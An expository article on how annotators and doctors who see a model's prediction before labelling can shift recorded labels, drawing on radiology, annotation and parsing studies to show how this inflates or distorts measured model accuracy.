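# Labels produced by people who have already seen a model's prediction

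## How a prediction can shape the label it is scored against

A predictive model uses facts about a case to guess something its users don't yet know, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, a borrower will repay a loan, or a parliament will pass a bill. People measure the model's accuracy by comparing its guesses with recorded answers, called labels. Many labels now come from people who have already seen the model's output. Annotators correct a model's suggestions, doctors confirm or reject its diagnoses, and the people who settle forecasting questions often know what the forecast was. Seeing the output can lead them to record an answer closer to it, and the output can also lead to events that change the answer. In both cases, the model's score changes for reasons other than its skill.

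Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays flags an emergency patient's film as pneumonia. The doctor opens the film, sees the flag beside it and writes "pneumonia" in the record. Months later, the hospital's data team measures the model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with the recorded diagnoses, and this case counts as a match. The patient may well have had pneumonia, but the doctor's diagnosis was based partly on the flag, and the team can't tell from the match alone what the doctor would have written without it.

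The prediction in this story is the model's output. The true state is the actual condition of the patient's lungs, and the label is the answer in the record, which may differ from the true state. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs fit a set of labels, and they test it by scoring it against labels they kept out of training. The team may use the same record to test this year's model and to train next year's.

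In medicine, the test being evaluated is called the index test, and the method it is compared against is called the reference standard. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for one that is free of error. Under the guideline, researchers should also report whether the people who assessed the reference standard had access to the index test's results. In the pneumonia story, the reference standard is the diagnosis of a doctor who had already seen the index test's result, the model's prediction.

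Some labels leave little room for opinion. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients, which already included any deaths or complications. They contrast it with a model that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. No recorded event establishes what such a photograph shows, so the model's developers validated it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

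Diagnosing pneumonia in an emergency department is closer to the retinal photographs. Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, followed 1,385 patients whom emergency doctors in Hannover had diagnosed with pneumonia. About half (663) still had that diagnosis at discharge. The hospital is a transplant centre with difficult cases, and other recent cohorts put the disagreement nearer 12%. Among children with cough and fever, *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments* reports that emergency doctors recorded typical bacterial pneumonia in 51% of 247 cases and an expert panel in 18%. The discharge diagnosis and the panel's verdict are also labels and can be wrong too. Still, gaps this large mean that the evidence often leaves the diagnosis uncertain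 enough for a model's prediction to influence it.

### Offline conditions

Scoring takes place under offline conditions when the prediction has no causal influence on the label. Put another way, for a fixed case and a fixed true state, the label does not depend on the prediction. Write X for the case, T for its true state at the moment of prediction, Ŷ for the prediction and L for the label. The condition is then that

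P(L | X, T, do(Ŷ = y)) is the same for every y,

where "do" means that someone sets the model's output by hand and leaves everything else alone. The "do" matters. A fixed model returns the same output whenever it receives the same film, so ordinary records never contain one film with two different outputs, and nobody can read the influence straight off them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) draws the situation as a causal diagram in which the features of a case affect the outcome directly and also by way of the prediction. Offline conditions are the diagram with the arrow from prediction to label missing.

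The condition allows the prediction and label to match closely, since both depend on the film and a good model will usually agree with a careful reader. It also allows the label to be wrong, as when a tired doctor misreads the film with the flag switched off.

Applying the condition to the patient above means asking whether the doctor would have written the same thing if the flag had been "normal". The doctor probably would have if the film shows a dense white patch across a whole lobe, but perhaps not if it shows a faint shadow. Researchers can run a version of this swap. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an investigator chose the "Abnormal" or "Normal" result that radiologists saw beside each chest film, with no real AI involved. The same radiologists also read films with no AI result as a control. In a mammography experiment that Abou Mrad and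 colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, so the suggestions did influence what those readers reported.

Whether a test meets the offline condition also depends on which model is being scored. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes labels from 17 specialist radiologists, who viewed chest films alongside findings that a language model had extracted from the original reports. They chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", and were told to choose "Agree Mostly" when the suggested findings were plausible, even if subtle or open to interpretation. Three radiologists reviewed each film independently, but all three had seen the same suggestion, so their agreement does not amount to three separate checks on it. Using these labels to score the model that made the suggestions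 would fail the offline condition, because its output influenced the labels. A different, later model did not influence them, so scoring it would meet the condition, though it may still share some of the first model's mistakes.

### The judgement, evidence and event paths

The flag on the patient's film can reach her record by different routes, and they call for different remedies.

On the judgement path, the prediction changes how the doctor reads the same evidence, without any change in the patient's lungs. A shadow at the base of the lung that might have passed for a fold of tissue now looks like infection. This may happen through anchoring, the pull of a judgement towards a value seen beforehand, or through automation bias, which is relying on an automated suggestion more than its reliability warrants. It may also happen because the doctor has good reason to trust the model.

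On the evidence path, the flag changes what evidence the doctor has. The doctor is unsure about the film and orders a CT scan, which shows the lungs in far more detail and settles the diagnosis. Her lungs are again the same, but the record now rests on better information. *Organizational Benefits of Ultra-Low-Dose Chest CT Compared to Chest Radiography* gives an idea of how much a further test can matter. Emergency and discharge diagnoses agreed for 87% of inpatients who had a low-dose chest CT and 68% of those who had a plain X-ray. Doctors chose which scan each patient got, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the patients. Extra scrutiny of flagged patients causes a problem for scoring. If only they get a CT, the scan catches the model's false alarms, but the pneumonias the model missed can stay out of the record.

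On the event path, the prediction changes the course of the illness. The doctor starts antibiotics at once and the infection clears. If a team scores the model on whether the patient was seriously ill three days later, the correct warning counts as a false alarm. People often make predictions in order to change events. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people predict a medical condition early so that they can prevent it.

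The event path can also make a wrong prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patient dies without it, the prediction looks correct, and the death goes into the data for the next version of the model. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* makes the same point about predicting recovery from brain injury. If the outcome is poor whenever doctors predict a poor one, the false alarms stay hidden, and new data cannot correct them.

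The event path changes the true state, while the judgement and evidence paths do not, and this determines what can be recovered afterwards. A second radiologist can read the woman's film without the flag, and a research team can pay for CT scans of unflagged patients. But nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Because the event path can change the true state, the definition of offline conditions fixes that state at the moment of prediction. Otherwise, a label that accurately reports a patient's state three days later would count as unaffected by the prediction, even though the prediction had changed that state. A forecast about the future has no present state to fix, so the test is whether events, and the record of them, would have been the same under a different forecast.

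In practice the paths overlap, because a doctor who accepts a prediction tends to act on it. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts from a system that predicts patient deterioration on hospital wards in Toronto. They found that agreement with an alert was associated with further clinical action.

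The paths can also look identical in the data. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) define a process in which a false alarm becomes the recorded label with some probability p, while the features of the case stay the same. In their main example, which follows the event path, a model wrongly predicts death, doctors move the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The same rule also describes a doctor who copies a false flag into a healthy patient's record. Both cases add a row with unchanged features and a positive label to the dataset. Adam and colleagues simulated repeated retraining on such rows, mostly in the worst case of p = 1, and warn that a model can come to predict its own earlier outputs while its score on the recorded labels looks steady or even improves.

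*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) contains the published scheme closest to this division. It sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision alters. A lender who charges a risky-looking borrower more interest makes default more likely, which is the event path. A lender who learns about repayment only from people who received loans is missing records, which is closer to the evidence path. The scheme has no separate category for a person who reads unchanged evidence differently. That case would have to be grouped with changes to the outcome, but it is important enough to need its own category when studying confirmed labels, the ones people give after seeing the prediction.

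Economists studied the general problem long before machine learning existed. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast defeats itself, because it causes activity that alters the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the argument from there. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the outcome is a function of the forecast, y = R(ŷ), with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = ŷ somewhere, and there the forecast equals the outcome it causes. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of performative prediction in machine learning, which concerns predictions that influence what they predict. Their framework lets the data depend on the model in use and leaves the mechanism open, so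 it can cover a prediction that changes a doctor's reading as well as one that leads the doctor to prescribe a drug. It also distinguishes two ways to get a low error: learning, which fits the data as they stand, and steering, which moves the data to where the model's errors are small. If a doctor signs whatever prediction appears on the screen, then R(ŷ) = ŷ and every prediction comes true, which is the extreme case of steering. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, however predictions influence the data, and shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

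### When agreement is a good sign

Doctors can still be right to agree with a model, since a good prediction is evidence they would be wrong to ignore. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* reports that physicians read chest X-rays more accurately with an AI system's help, and that non-radiologists using it did as well as radiologists. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, readers found some disease only after the model had flagged it. The model alone outperformed the readers even when they had its help, so deferring to it more would probably have produced better labels.

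Seeing a model's prediction can make a doctor's labels more accurate but less useful for testing the model. Suppose a doctor sees a faint shadow on a film and thinks there is a 50% chance of pneumonia. On films like this, the model flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who do not. A flag therefore raises the probability of pneumonia to 90%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 10%, so a sensible doctor will always write down the model's answer. These labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 50% if the doctor had guessed without the model. But the model scores 100% against them, although its true accuracy is 90%. It would still score 100% if it were much less accurate than the doctor believed, because the doctor would still copy its answers. The doctor was not careless, and nobody could have written better labels with the same information.

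Offline tests are not always fair either. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect model. Scored against the labels in the public repository that supplied the images, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the images without seeing the old labels or the model's output. On the 27 images that this panel could classify clearly, accuracy against the panel's grades rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The panel's members often disagreed, and 27 images are few, so this does not prove that the help was worthless. But the model's developers had trained it on labels from the same repository, so it could have inherited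 their errors, and a student who accepted an inherited error would have been marked correct.

The best diagnosis for the woman in the emergency department uses all the available information, including the flag. But to evaluate the flag, the data team needs a diagnosis that would have been the same without it.

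## Why people move towards a suggested label

Suppose the doctor in the emergency department labels a film "pneumonia" but would have labelled it "normal" without the model's flag. The flag may have anchored the doctor's reading, or the doctor may have trusted the software too much, which is automation bias. A tired doctor may also agree to save effort, whatever they think of the software, if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a typed justification. Or the doctor may be right to agree, because the model is good at spotting faint pneumonias. This is justified deference, which means relying on a suggestion as much as its reliability warrants.

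The recorded label is the same whatever the doctor's reason for accepting the suggestion, but the reasons call for different responses. Making it easier to disagree should help a doctor who is saving effort, but will do little for one who has misread the shadow. A hospital would not want to discourage deference that improves its diagnoses.

### Random numbers and good advice

The classic demonstration of anchoring used a number that carried no information about the answer. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

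A model's output usually carries information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling it a bias when people follow AI advice that turns out to be wrong. His main example is a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class with help from an AI's predictions. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match. In the test, they reversed some of its predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers with less time to answer followed the reversed predictions more often, and the researchers took this as evidence of anchoring.

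Some simple arithmetic supports Collins. Suppose a worker alone is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree on a pass-or-fail question, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is 85% accurate, the chance that it is the AI is

(0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) ≈ 79%.

A worker with no other information should therefore follow the AI every time. This reasoning is sound, but it relies on a false accuracy figure that the researchers supplied. With the AI's real accuracy of 58%, the same formula gives 48%, so the worker would do slightly better to ignore the AI.

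Collins thinks people trust a good model too little more often than too much. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which some people who had chosen to use a statistical model could change ten of its forecasts. Their changes made the forecasts worse. He also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

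His objection is a good one, but deference is justified only when it has a sound basis. The workers in the student experiment relied on a stated accuracy figure. An annotation company may also give its annotators such a figure, but it may be too high if it was calculated from labels that earlier annotators had confirmed.

### Counting the suggestions that survive

Researchers can learn more by showing people suggestions they know to be wrong and counting how many survive. They also have to count the correct suggestions that people wrongly change. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, define the two rates as

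undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions,

overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected / all correct suggestions.

People can err by accepting a wrong suggestion or by rejecting a right one. Someone who accepts every suggestion without looking makes the first error on 100% of wrong suggestions and the second on 0% of right ones, and someone who rejects everything does the reverse. If a change to the task lowers one error rate and raises the other, people have probably become more or less willing to accept suggestions in general. If both rates fall, they have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Collins points out that in the student experiment, every condition that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

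Researchers need to know how people label the same cases without a suggestion, because some would make the same mistake anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That definition includes trainees who would have chosen the same wrong answer unaided.

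Even with all these counts, it can be unclear why people move towards a suggested label. A person who sensibly trusts a model that is right 90% of the time will let some of its errors through. To show automation bias, researchers have to compare how much the person relies on the model with how reliable the person had reason to expect it to be. To show that people are saving effort, researchers can change how much effort it takes to disagree while keeping the suggestions the same.

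### The emissions experiment

Beck and colleagues took their ideas from survey research. Survey offices turn free-text answers into codes, so that "I drive a lorry" becomes an occupation number, and a second coder may check the code with the first coder's choice in view. The researchers adapted four principles that Lyberg and colleagues had set out in 2012 to explain why such checks go wrong:

1. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a code without examining it.
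2. They use rules of thumb instead of weighing each case.
3. Liking or trusting the source of a code can override their own reasoning.
4. They expect a system to follow some logic, so they rely on it even when it has made a mistake.

The first three principles led to testable predictions. The researchers did not test the fourth because they could not observe what annotators expected of the system.

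Researchers recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and had each of them check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a pre-annotation, a suggested label for the annotator to accept or correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables, but presented them as coming from an AI. One screen, for example, gave a company's 2020 emissions in one category as 533 "according to the AI". The researchers knew the right answers from earlier work by experts.

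The experiment varied three things at random. Some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. A week beforehand, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation, which the researchers presented as a separate study.

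Having to supply a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. In the raw comparison, they accepted more of the wrong ones, as the researchers had expected, but they also changed fewer of the correct ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. In their abstract, they emphasise the accepted errors and leave out the offsetting benefit.

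The article plots its adjusted results without printing the numbers, but the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), gives them for an earlier version of the analysis. The estimate implies that a worker who would otherwise accept a third of the wrong suggestions would accept about 36% of them if they had to supply corrections, but it is uncertain enough that there may be no effect. The fall in overcorrection is much clearer. So the extra work made people more willing to leave suggestions unchanged, but the evidence that they accepted more wrong ones is weaker than the abstract implies.

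Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. In the thesis, people who were offered the bonus and also had to supply corrections rejected even fewer suggestions, which Beck finds hard to explain.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. People with a favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. By the thesis's estimates, if a sceptical worker accepted a third of the wrong suggestions, a comparable worker with a favourable view would accept about 41%. Time spent on the task mattered more than attitude. If a worker in the fastest quarter accepted a third of the wrong suggestions, a comparable slower worker would accept a little over a fifth. One difference between ethnic groups was also larger than the effect of attitude, so the thesis doesn't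 quite support Beck and colleagues' claim that attitude is the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. Nobody assigned attitudes or working speed at random, so either could reflect something else, such as carefulness.

The kind of mistake made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category in the table, but only 31% of the mistakes they could see only by understanding the reporting rules. Those rules could also lead participants to reject a correct answer. Only 21% accepted the correct suggestion for a table from BlackBerry.

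Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors people would have made on their own. Most participants may have failed to understand the rules even without seeing an AI's answer.

### Radiologists with an AI beside them

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who might be expected to resist suggested labels better than online workers. The halved accuracy that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite comes from this experiment. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which describes how suspicious a finding looks and guides the next step in care. Beside each mammogram they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. It was correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

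| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced readers also moved further towards it than the others did.

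These differences are very large, but each one combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because the radiologists always had a suggestion. The differences therefore can't be used to compare reading with AI to reading without it. The radiologists also had reason to trust the system, because it was right on the first ten mammograms. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who started with no opinion about its accuracy might then reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time, (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), but it was right on only 70% of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, rates the study's internal validity as strong but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

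In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. The AI had not marked these cancers, and the readers seem to have taken that as a suggestion that there was nothing to find.

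Readers correctly cleared 39% of the AI's false alarms when they used the AI, compared with 21% of the same cases when they worked alone. Automation bias would predict the opposite. The system gives each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one normal mammogram with marks scoring 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI round always came second, so practice may have played a part. AuntMinnie also notes that this was a pilot study.

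In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without a commercial AI system. At sites where the system raised a false alarm, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 63% of their unaided readings that there was no aneurysm. This fell to 23% when they could see the false alarm, while the three very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The same system raised the share of real aneurysms that the inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%, so they had good reason to give weight to its suggestions.

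Readers can also be more likely to correct a machine's error than a colleague's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms. The first reading came at random from an AI system or one of five other radiologists, and the second readers knew the source in half of the cases. Their odds of reaching the correct decision after an equally wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. They corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not.

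Even so, many errors remained. Across 1,760 readings of single breasts, the first reader was wrong 446 times, and the second reader corrected 213 of these errors (48%). The second readers overturned 49% of the false alarms and found 38% of the missed cancers. They also introduced errors, dismissing 13 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had correctly found and raising false alarms in 55 of the 998 breasts that the first reader had correctly cleared. They had received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures beforehand. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had seen only ten AI answers, all correct, which may help explain why wrong suggestions went uncorrected more often there.

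The size of the effect therefore varies considerably between experiments. In a study from Milan, which AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reported in July 2026, readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases. In other studies, AI helped on balance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with an AI system than without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane cites both the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% and a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the cancer detection rate of breast specialists. These results are compatible because most experiments on automation bias deliberately include many wrong suggestions, while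 a good system in everyday use gives far fewer. Following such a system can improve average performance even though readers also accept its rare errors.

### Annotators who corrected the model

Two studies from 2021 offer more encouraging evidence about whether people can reject bad suggestions. In the first, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues observed 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, as they marked up hospital notes. The clinicians had to find each phrase that referred to a medical concept and match it to one of more than 400,000 entries in a standard vocabulary. In the second half of the study, most of the clinicians worked on notes in which software had already marked and labelled the more common terms.

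The clinicians handled the suggested labels well, accepting more than 99% of the fully correct ones. The median clinician accepted only 17% of the wrong labels. They were less strict with phrases that should not have been labelled at all, and on average kept 33% of the labels on these. Some of the remaining errors look like snap judgements based on a label's name. For example, ten clinicians let the software label a persistent cough as "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance.

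The suggestions had a larger effect on what the clinicians added themselves. Some less obvious concepts had no suggestion. Clinicians who had suggestions elsewhere in the notes marked a median of 58% of these concepts, compared with 74% for those who worked without suggestions. Only three clinicians worked without suggestions in this half of the study, but a similar difference appears in a comparison with the first half, when nobody had pre-filled labels. Clinicians who now had suggestions found 12% fewer of the less obvious concepts on average than they had in the first half, while the others found 4% more. In the exit survey, everyone who had used the suggestions said that the suggestions made the remaining concepts easier to mark.

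Counting accepted errors would not detect this effect, because nobody can accept or reject a label that the model never suggested. If a model were scored against these notes, many of the concepts it missed would not be counted as errors.

In the second study, suggestions clearly improved the labels. For *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues (Tilman Beck, not the Jacob Beck of the emissions experiment) asked 21 German-speaking students to sort tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. Seven students worked without suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that the researchers later retrained on each student's answers. Accuracy on 60 tweets that experts had already labelled was 71% without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83%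 with the retrained one. Agreement between students, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.78 with the fixed model and 0.65 with the retrained one.

On those 60 tweets, though, the fixed model's suggestions were right 97% of the time and the retrained model's 94%. Students would have done even better by accepting every suggestion, which fits Collins's view that people often trust good advice too little. So few suggestions were wrong that we can learn almost nothing from these tweets about how well the students resisted errors.

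On the new tweets, the students accepted around 70% of the suggestions and showed no sign of becoming less critical as they went on. This acceptance rate was close to the fixed model's accuracy, which was 68% on tweets held back from its training. It is less certain that the students rejected the right suggestions, because the new tweets had no expert labels, but the researchers give examples of obvious mistakes that students corrected. In one, the model had labelled a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on government policy.

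The higher agreement is weak evidence of quality. The students, who had all seen the same model's suggestions, reached 0.78, while the four experts who wrote the guidelines had reached only 0.54 on their own set of 200 tweets. Part of the students' agreement probably came from the suggestions. In the emissions study, Beck and colleagues warn generally against judging pre-annotated data by how well annotators agree. They cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when annotators started from a model's output.

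### When the pull is strong

A suggestion influences people most when the case is ambiguous or difficult. The emissions workers caught most wrong digits but few errors that depended on the reporting rules, and radiologists show a similar pattern. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers overturned 63% of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous task, but cautions that specialists might resist them better. The BlackBerry table shows that difficulty can also lead people to reject a correct suggestion.

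Effort matters mainly when agreeing is much easier than disagreeing. The clinicians in the hospital-notes study could accept a label with a single click, and some did so in less than a second. Beck, Lee and colleagues excluded one student who had spent under a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything, so their results leave out the clearest case of someone saving effort. Doctors can also worry about the legal consequences of disagreeing. Two of the radiologists who looked for aneurysms told Kim and colleagues that this concern would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

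The evidence on early impressions is weaker. The radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment and the aneurysm study began with correct examples, but neither study had a group that began with errors. The emissions experiment did have such a group and found no meaningful difference. People's expectations of a system on a particular kind of case may matter more. In the first half of their study, Levy and colleagues gave 13 of the clinicians a list of ten possible labels for each phrase they marked. For seven of the 13, chosen at random, the researchers left the right label out of some lists where the software would normally have shown it. These seven correctly labelled an average of 53% of the affected phrases, compared with 76% for the other clinicians. The seven searched beyond the list 73% of the time for these phrases, and 82% of the time for phrases on which the unaltered software also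 failed. The researchers infer that the clinicians searched less where they expected the software to list the right label.

Trust is the explanation with the most consistent support, although it is hard to separate from good judgement. Emissions workers with more favourable attitudes tended to accept more errors, and inexperienced radiologists, who had the most to gain from help, generally deferred most to the suggestions. In the hospital-notes study, skill at the task offered little protection against wrong suggestions. The clinician who accepted 58% of the wrong labels had been more accurate than average before the suggestions appeared, and the one who accepted only 8% had been less accurate than average.

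Trust can change how sure people feel even when their answer stays the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for revising their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

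## Accuracy measured against labels the model helped to make

When a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, the wrong label enters the dataset and the model's error counts as a correct answer. If the reviewer instead changes a correct suggestion, the model's correct answer counts as an error. Whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low depends on which mistake reviewers make more often.

### The arithmetic of inflation

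Take a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a film shows pneumonia. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of cases in which its answer matches the true state. A reviewer sees each answer, keeps it with probability k if it is right, and changes it with probability c if it is wrong. The answer can match the final label in two ways. It may be right and survive, which happens in a share ak of all cases, or it may be wrong and slip through, which happens in a share (1 − a)(1 − c). Together these give

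measured accuracy = ak + (1 − a)(1 − c).

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer keeps 98% of its right answers and catches half of its wrong ones. Then

(0.80 × 0.98) + (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.784 + 0.100 = 0.884.

The model scores 88.4%, and its error rate appears to be 11.6% when it is really 20%.

Now suppose a blind labeller, who never sees the model's answers, gets 5% of cases wrong, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores

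(0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.77.

Blind labels also contain errors, and here they understate the model's accuracy by 3 points, while the confirmed labels overstate it by more than 8 points.

In the emissions experiment's terms, 1 − c is the undercorrection rate and 1 − k is the overcorrection rate. The score is too high when the reviewer accepts more wrong answers than they change from right to wrong, that is, when (1 − a)(1 − c) is greater than a(1 − k). In the example, for every 100 cases, the reviewer accepts ten wrong answers and changes fewer than two right answers to wrong ones. A very accurate model can score slightly below its true accuracy because it makes so few errors for the reviewer to miss. If it is right 98% of the time and the reviewer behaves as before, it scores 97%.

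Confirmed labels also understate improvement. If a new version of the 80% model is right 90% of the time and the same reviewer checks its answers, it scores 93.2%, so a gain of ten points is measured as less than five. The measured gain is the real gain multiplied by k + c − 1, which is 0.48 here. If the reviewer accepts everything, the measured gain is zero because both versions score 100%.

The effect on a competing model can be worse. Suppose a rival is also right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. Someone scores it on the labels that the reviewer made from the first model's answers. Those labels are right in 88.4% of cases, so the rival scores

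(0.80 × 0.884) + (0.20 × 0.116) = 0.73.

Two equally good models now appear to be 15 points apart. But if the rival makes many of the same mistakes, some of the first model's errors that labelers accepted will also match the rival's answers. With these numbers, the rival's score rises above its true accuracy once it shares more than about 56% of the first model's mistakes.

### Two parsers and three gold standards

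Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) gave an early demonstration of both effects in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. They studied parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence. For each word, a parser picks the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between them. In "she reads books", the head of "she" is "reads", and the relation is subject. Researchers commonly built the reference labels for this task by having people correct a parser's output. They call these labels a gold standard, even though the labels may contain errors.

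The researchers took 360 sentences (6,979 words and punctuation marks) from essays by learners of English and made three gold standards for them. For the first, one person labelled each sentence from scratch and a second person reviewed the labels. For the other two, a third person corrected the output of the Turbo parser and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. Five trained students took these four roles at random for each sentence, and the remaining student judged quality. The reviewers did not know whether they were correcting a person's labels or a program's. They had to remove a mark from each line to approve its labels, so they could not approve a line by overlooking it.

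The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words for which a parser has both the right head and the right relation. The two parsers scored as follows:

| Scored against | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human gold | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers' outputs are the same in every row. They are practically tied on the human gold, but the Turbo parser leads by 4.3 points on the corrected Turbo output, and the RBG parser leads by 3.5 on the corrected RBG output. A team that used either corrected output as its gold standard to choose a parser would pick the parser whose output had been corrected to make it.

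Each parser outscores the other on labels made by correcting its own output, because the reviewers left some of its mistakes in place. A Turbo mistake left in the labels counts as correct for Turbo and as an error for RBG wherever RBG had the right answer. The model-specific part of the inflation is the difference between a parser's score on its own corrected output and its score on the other's, which is 4.7 points for Turbo and 3.0 for RBG.

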